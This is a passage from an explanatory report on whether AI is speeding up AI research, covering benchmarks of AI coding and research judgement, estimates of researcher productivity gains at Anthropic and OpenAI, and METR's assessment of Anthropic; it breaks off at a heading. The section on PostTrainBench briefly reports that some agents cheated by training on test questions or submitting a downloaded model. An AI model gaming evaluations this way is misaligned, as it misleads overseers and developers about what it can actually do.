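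METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a full score. A model scored 50% if reviewers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. Scores based on their decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's.

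Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the bug. The mix of failures changed from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were patches that worked but were badly written, and fewer were patches that failed the tests.

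METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can try again after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions would probably have fixed many of the problems. The bugs were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. The size of the gap is well established for these models, but it's not clear whether the gap was widening. The reviewers' scores rose more slowly than the grader's across all five models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best of their time.

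The finding is also based on models that are now a year old. Anthropic says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though its staff don't fully agree. Repeating METR's study with current models would provide better evidence than either the older finding or the staff's opinions.

### Where checking is easy

METR built most of its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained and precisely specified, so that a program could score them. Few jobs are like that, and METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that no model in the original paper had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the choice of tasks is still biased toward self-contained, precisely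 specified work.

Benchmarks understate AI's abilities on some tasks by an even larger margin. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt looked at very large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. In March 2026 he estimated that the 50% horizon on such projects was between a month and several years, about 20 times METR's figure, when he had expected about four times. He thought the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter.

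According to Greenblatt, easy checking helps a model after training as well as during it. The model can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. On most other work, the model has to find its mistakes by judgement, which it still does poorly.

He saw the contrast in his own experiments. On two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years of labour, his agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work after he spent an hour or two guiding them. The code was poor, but much of it worked. When he asked agents to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent much of their time tweaking details or waiting for runs to finish. These are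 one researcher's estimates from a handful of unnamed tasks, but he used the same model and tools throughout, so those probably don't explain the difference.

Greenblatt thought horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far wider gap. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, whereas the internal horizons work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

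The choice of 80% probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose that a quarter of the requests in a company are impossible, or so vague that nobody could satisfy them. Even a perfect agent would then succeed only 75% of the time on tasks of every length, so it would have no 80% horizon at all. If the share were just under a fifth, an agent would have to succeed at almost every request that was possible to reach 80%, and its 80% horizon could be very short. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the replies to his argument. An 80% horizon of minutes therefore doesn't show the limit of what the models can do, but it is a fair reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of office work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) supports similar caution. She tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a small research organisation, and none met the standard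 it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its own capabilities index.

Agents now excel at some of the work in AI research. Greenblatt lists writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most of the rest either takes expensive computing power to check or depends on judgement about what to try and how to read the result. Even speeding up a full-size training run is only partly checkable, because showing that a change does no harm may require another expensive run. He therefore expects that agents with great skill only at easily checked tasks would speed up a lab moderately, and that something else would soon hold it back. He allows, however, that if agents became cheap and fast enough at such tasks, a lab might find ways to make progress through enormous numbers of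 very small experiments, which people have never had the labour to attempt.

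## Can AI choose and judge research, or only carry it out?

If AI could run any experiment but couldn't tell which ones were worth running, a lab could take on more projects only as fast as its researchers could decide what to try and what the results meant. These decisions take research judgement, often called research taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments, interpreting results and dropping ideas that fail. Bad judgement would also waste the lab's computing power. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark from 1,099 real research proposals, warn that agents with no reliable way to reject bad ideas early may repeat flawed methods on a larger scale.

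### Training a model without help

A newly trained language model, called a base model, mostly continues text. Companies turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, or further training on examples and feedback. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this alone. Each agent received a small base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. It had to find its own data, choose a method and write the training code. The test covered four base models and seven benchmarks. The table gives average scores, in percent, on five of the benchmarks and the weighted average for all seven.

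| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with worked examples in the prompt | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developer's own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
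| All seven, weighted | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent, but its large gain was in function calling, where a model turns a request into a correctly written command for another program. On the other benchmarks, its ten hours of training helped the models about as much as a few worked examples in the prompt, or less. That training probably taught the models the expected answer format more than any new ability.

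Agents could beat a model's developers on a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's models to score 89% on function calling, while Google's assistant, which has to be good at many things, scored 67%. Agents also made elementary mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 once started a training run that would have taken nearly 15 hours when it had only ten. The run timed out after almost six hours, and the agent started again with a tenth of the data. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

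Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's assistant. It beat the assistant at function calling but scored 14% in creative writing, compared with 49% for the assistant and 37% for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the remaining gap may come from how agents organise their work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores by giving agents a more structured workflow, for example with explicit steps for planning and evaluation.

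### Choosing the next experiment

PostTrainBench doesn't separate judgement from programming skill, since an agent with good ideas can still fail because of a bug. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests judgement separately. The model under test describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked through the same coding agent with the same limit of 40 hours of computing on one H100. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

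The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the best expert attempt at a task. A model that takes 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, so the best attempt at each task was the best of about three people's. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

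Leading models are rapidly getting faster at matching an expert's result, but their lead over that result is growing much more slowly. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The final score they reach within 40 hours, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

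An AI reviewer with web access sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality and found none with a new component. It found none among the experts' solutions either, which weakens the result as evidence that AI can't do original research. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

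Choosing experiments better has the same effect as adding chips, so it could strengthen the feedback loop. On TasteVal, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the efficiency of experiments by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether the loop could sustain itself, but left out research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn added it and found that, in a fully automated lab, the loop would sustain itself across most of Cunningham and colleagues' range for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These results assume that progress on single-chip tasks carries over to a company's research, which runs many experiments at once on far more chips.

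Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, gave each model the work up to that point and asked it to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

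As Anthropic acknowledges, this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because the test included only moments when their choices had turned out badly. It might have made worse choices than they did at the many moments when they chose well. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

### A whole project with a fixed goal

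In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score runs from 0%, where the strong model only matches its supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and the scoring method, so the result is good evidence that AI can find methods when it has a measurable target, but little evidence that it can decide which problems matter.

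### Shallow and deep ideas

A harder test is whether agents can improve something that people have already spent years improving. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April, METR classified each record by how deep the idea was and where it came from. METR did this with help from an AI coding agent and published the results in *Notes*, its series of rough research updates.

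Four of the records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and all used or adapted existing techniques. The deepest human contribution was Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters during training. It cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. But METR doesn't conclude that people have deeper ideas than agents, because four records are too few and they look much like a random sample of recent human ones.

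Shallow and moderate ideas account for a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ones. This fits Anthropic's argument that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. But many small improvements refine an earlier deep idea, so the factor of 1.5 probably understates how much deep ideas mattered.

Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps, reaching 2,930. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between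 those two figures, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

No run produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found the same winning ideas, so the large gap between models came mostly from how well they ran and interpreted experiments. The weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad run or mistook their own programming errors for flaws in the idea. The stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also began testing pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

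### The apple-picking model

Agents can thus set records on well-studied problems without being able to replace the people who work on them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, whereas people can pick at any height. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is:

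U = p × e^(−(H + G)) + (1 − p) × e^(−H)

- U is the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet.
- p is the share within the agents' reach.
- H is the human search effort so far, meaning spending multiplied by how fast it finds improvements.
- G is the agents' search effort, measured in the same way.

Suppose the agents can find 60% of all improvements, and people have already found half of those and half of the rest, so U is 50%. An agent run with G = 2 lowers U to 24%. A second run of the same size lowers it only to 21%, and further runs can't bring it below 20%. People don't face this limit, so they would halve U to 12% by repeating their original effort after the first agent run.

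In the usual models of automated research, better AI raises the pace of progress for as long as labs use it. In the apple-picking model, progress jumps with each generation of agents, then returns to the pace that people can sustain. A lab should therefore spend on agents first and return to human research when the agents' gains run out. In practice, companies release models so often that the jumps may blend into smooth, fast progress.

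Agents could still set off a self-sustaining acceleration, but only if each round of improvements they find expands what the next generation can find by more than the previous round did. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just slightly too hard for current agents to find.

Companies could test the model's predictions. Agents should beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. An agent should also find few improvements to code that an equally capable agent has already improved, while people should keep improving that code at the same proportional rate as before. If agents kept making progress as their budgets grew, or came up with ideas as deep as Muon, the model would be a poor guide.

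METR's speedrun agents fit the first prediction, since they more or less stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Fable 5's best run fits less well. It saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the following week or so, so its progress had slowed sharply but had not yet stopped.

Progress in mathematics suggests that AI's reach can grow quickly. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". That was in April, before the wave of AI results described earlier. The apple-picking model allows for robots that grow taller, so these results don't refute it, but they weaken any forecast that relies on the high apples staying out of reach for long. The model also leaves out the help AI gives human researchers, and assumes that one discovery never brings others within reach.

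### Judging an idea before anyone tries it

In all the projects above, a score eventually showed whether an idea worked. A lab also has to decide which projects to start, often long before it can measure their value. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

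The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to predict which one that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing in a test this small, and the other leading models were indistinguishable from guessing.

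The test behind the 77% measures agreement with experts. It can't show whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. Before filtering and discussion, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The benchmark keeps the cases with a clear preference, and the models judged them without discussion.

Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Developers may be able to correct this bias more easily than a general lack of judgement, but the models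 would still not match the experts.

### Why the results differ

Models do well when they can try an idea and soon see a score, and poorly when they have to judge its worth in advance. This comparison is imperfect because TasteVal and TASTE use different subjects and different standards of success. Jaffe and Sherburn provide better evidence from an experiment that hid the scoring method on four TasteVal tasks, so models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and 0.54 is a lower bound because the experts had seen the scoring method. But the model and the tasks stayed the same, so hiding the scoring method is a likely reason for the drop.

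Models are also improving more slowly at predicting results than at finding good ones by trial and error. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given each experiment's description and the results of earlier runs. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. A model can do well on TasteVal without foreseeing results because it can run the experiments, but a lab can't try out every project that might take months.

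It isn't clear how much this would hold a lab back. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people could choose directions while Claude does the rest, so each researcher would steer far more work than before. It also thinks AI may eventually acquire judgement, as it has other skills it once lacked. The first argument depends on how many projects a person can direct well, which none of these tests measures. A company could test the second by having agents carry out both proposals in each TASTE pair and checking whether the experts or the models had picked the more useful one.

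## How much faster does AI make programmers and researchers?

If AI lets each researcher steer more work, people at AI companies should already be getting more done. The usual measure of this is labour uplift, which is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. An uplift of 2 means AI helps a team as much as doubling everyone's speed at everything, including meetings. Estimates for Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5 to 4 and come from very different kinds of evidence.

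### A randomised trial and its follow-up

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. It paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to do tasks they chose from their own open-source projects. Developers wrote down each task before starting, were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it, and recorded how long it took (method described in METR 2026, a report on a second trial). Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference in time should be due to AI.

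The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and experts had forecast a reduction of 38–39%, according to a METR summary reproduced by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, in a small group of developers working on code they knew well, so it is a poor guide to AI's effect today. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

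METR began the second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect.

METR considers this data only very weak evidence, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

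Leaving out a single task can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, although only a minority of developers and tasks were missing.

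The trial had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more people might refuse to take part, because developers become less willing to give up AI as the tools improve.

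### What agent transcripts reveal

Transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents are easier to collect as evidence, since nobody has to stop using AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 sessions that seven of METR's technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

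The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Deng treats them as a soft upper bound on each person's real uplift. In most of the 34 sessions she checked against human estimates, the language model's time estimate was longer than the person's. METR's staff also specialise, so they would have done much of the work faster without AI than a typical engineer.

A larger problem is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks". Deng looked at eight code changes by one colleague, who would not have made three or four of them without AI. Those three or four accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. An agent that builds a handy but unnecessary tool in ten minutes may be counted as saving eight hours without making the research go any faster.

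The person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials had developers handle one task at a time, so they could have missed gains from running several agents at once. But the work people give to a second or third agent may be less valuable than the work they give to the first.

### Half a day of faster coding

The transcripts cover only the hours people spend with an agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours at four times the usual speed, then spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same eight-hour day of work would have taken 20 hours, 16 for coding and four for meetings, so the overall speed-up is 2.5 times.

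The answer changes if the same split describes the researcher's day before AI arrived. The four hours of coding now take one hour and the meetings still take four, so the old day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. In Deng's version, coding would have filled 80% of the time without AI, so AI could speed up much more of the work. Estimating the overall speed-up therefore requires knowing both how much faster coding became and what share of the job it was before AI.

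If coding took half of people's working time before AI, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of two, however fast the coding gets. For faster coding alone to produce a fourfold speed-up, coding must have taken at least three quarters of their time. Otherwise AI has to speed up the rest of the job too, or people have to change what they do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Most of the companies' figures measure how much work they give to AI or how much it produces. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic notes that its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2024.

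The supervision figures that Chan and colleagues cite come closer to measuring labour uplift. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% took people almost no time, was as valuable as the rest, and would otherwise have gone undone, then people doing the other 74% at their old speed would have an uplift of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true uplift could be higher, but it would be lower if people gave AI the less important work.

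The rise is still striking. In an Anthropic survey from August 2025, most employees said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the survey recorded what people thought they could hand over, while the other measure recorded what AI did.

Anthropic's staff already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is the kind of bottleneck the calculation above predicts. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This suggests AI can do some of the reviewing too, though people would still have to catch the remaining bugs.

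In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth.

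These large numbers measure what goes into research, not what comes out. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 is not the number of researchers the agents could replace. An agent can do a day's human work in an hour, or run all day on something nobody uses. Spending is no better a guide to output. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August, and guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Their research output is unlikely to have quadrupled within weeks as well.

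OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its computing power had grown a great deal too, so agents may explain only part of the increase. The clearest sign of saved labour is that researchers post fewer requests for technical help to their colleagues, and one team stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. Agents that can fix such problems would reduce the need for this help, but more chips would not obviously do so.

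According to the same account, only a tiny part of what the agents write is high-level planning, which people still mostly do themselves, and people often have to step in on the longer tasks. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than any of these measures.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic says its eightfold rise in merged code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The company doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have no incentive to pad their code, but AI may write longer code than people do. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without access to AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they had access.

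When AI makes code easier to write, people are also tempted to write more than they need. Anthropic's 2025 study found that staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Users no doubt benefited, but Anthropic would never have paid for four years of that work, so the fixes didn't advance its research by four years.

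Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that even then, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that this would happen only if a company let its standards fall, since good teams check code before merging it. But reviewers may still accept code that works and has little value.

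In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise still implies a large uplift. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, begins with a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

- U is the labour uplift.
- M is the increase in code, here 8.
- β is the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI.

If β is a half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code, and that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

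The result exceeds the limit of 2 in the earlier calculation because Kwa assumes that researchers can use extra code in place of other work, for instance by running an experiment instead of debating what it would show. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their research, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. But they write eight times as much, which Kwa takes as a sign that they have found uses for it.

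Nobody knows how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa tries a range of values for the elasticity of substitution, where a higher value means easier replacement. The table shows what each value would imply if there were eight times as much code.

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
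| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how useful extra code is, because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is of little use, people will produce eight times as much only if coding has become extremely fast, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, people spend more of their day on it, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to produce the same output. The effects cancel most closely when M is e², about 7.4, which explains the title.

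The answer depends much more on β. Kwa uses one half because that was roughly the median of the values people he asked considered reasonable. The formula would give an uplift of 2 if coding had taken a third of researchers' time, and 4 if it had taken two thirds. Anthropic could narrow this range by reporting how its researchers spent their time before and after adopting coding agents.

Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. It falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1, if the code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough central figure from METR's trial. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise in output per person, from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. His central estimate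 of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

His colleague Nate Rush is less convinced. Rush thinks the code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, with roughly half of it worth very little, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. By Kwa's simplest formula, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. But if AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's first figure rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Rush's assumptions are reasonable enough that the merge figures alone can't establish an uplift above 2. The merge figures do make it hard to argue that AI has barely helped, because the extra code would then have to be almost worthless.

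### How fast people think they are

Anthropic has also asked its staff directly, and their answers have risen quickly.

| Survey of Anthropic staff | People asked | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | 2× (median), from 1.3× to 8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | 4× (median) |

The rise from 1.5 to 4 in seven months may partly reflect differences between the surveys, which asked different people different questions. Some of the rise is probably real, since the models improved a great deal over the same period. Anthropic finds the fourfold answer plausible but expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower.

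Greenblatt doubts it more strongly. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he points out that "productivity" can mean several things. Using AI to match the output of a company with four times as many staff is less impressive than matching one whose staff all work four times as fast, because extra people have to divide the work and coordinate. It would be less impressive still if employees meant only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

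Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a week on ordinary work without AI and 10 hours using an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so the researcher could honestly report a threefold gain. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as 10 hours of ordinary work, the researcher has gained nothing.

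In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

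METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected and now underestimate the gains. The respondents are also a poor sample of technical workers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

When Greenblatt was writing, the public knew almost nothing about how Anthropic had run its poll. Anthropic has since explained that it asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude at least some of the Cadillac tasks. But respondents still had to estimate what they would have produced without AI, and the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

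Greenblatt also found Anthropic's own statements hard to reconcile. Anthropic said that overall progress would not double until AI raised productivity roughly ten times as much as it currently did. If a fourfold gain meant that everyone worked four times as fast, the threshold would be about 40-fold, whereas Greenblatt thought fivefold would be enough. He accepted that Anthropic's claim could make sense if the survey mostly captured people's general impressions, but thought the company should then say so. His own guess, which he called imprecise, was an uplift of about 1.55-fold, and he thought well-informed Anthropic staff would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

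METR had earlier criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR learned little about the risk from the survey, because so few people had answered and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

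METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and direct the question to managers, who can compare many people's work. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means, even if they are not a representative sample. Companies could do both with little effort and check the answers against how much of the new code people still use a few months later.

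Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 now looks too low for late 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But when METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn, it found capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

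## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

Labour uplift matters for a software singularity only if it makes AI models improve faster. This effect, called progress acceleration, should be much smaller than the uplift because progress also depends on things other than labour. METR looked for this acceleration at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its findings on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

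*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither asked for nor received access to try them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had a possible conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

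The biggest limitation of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report opens with a notice disclosing this, along with Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which bear most directly on whether progress will keep accelerating.

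METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are very unsure how to combine it.

### A steeper line

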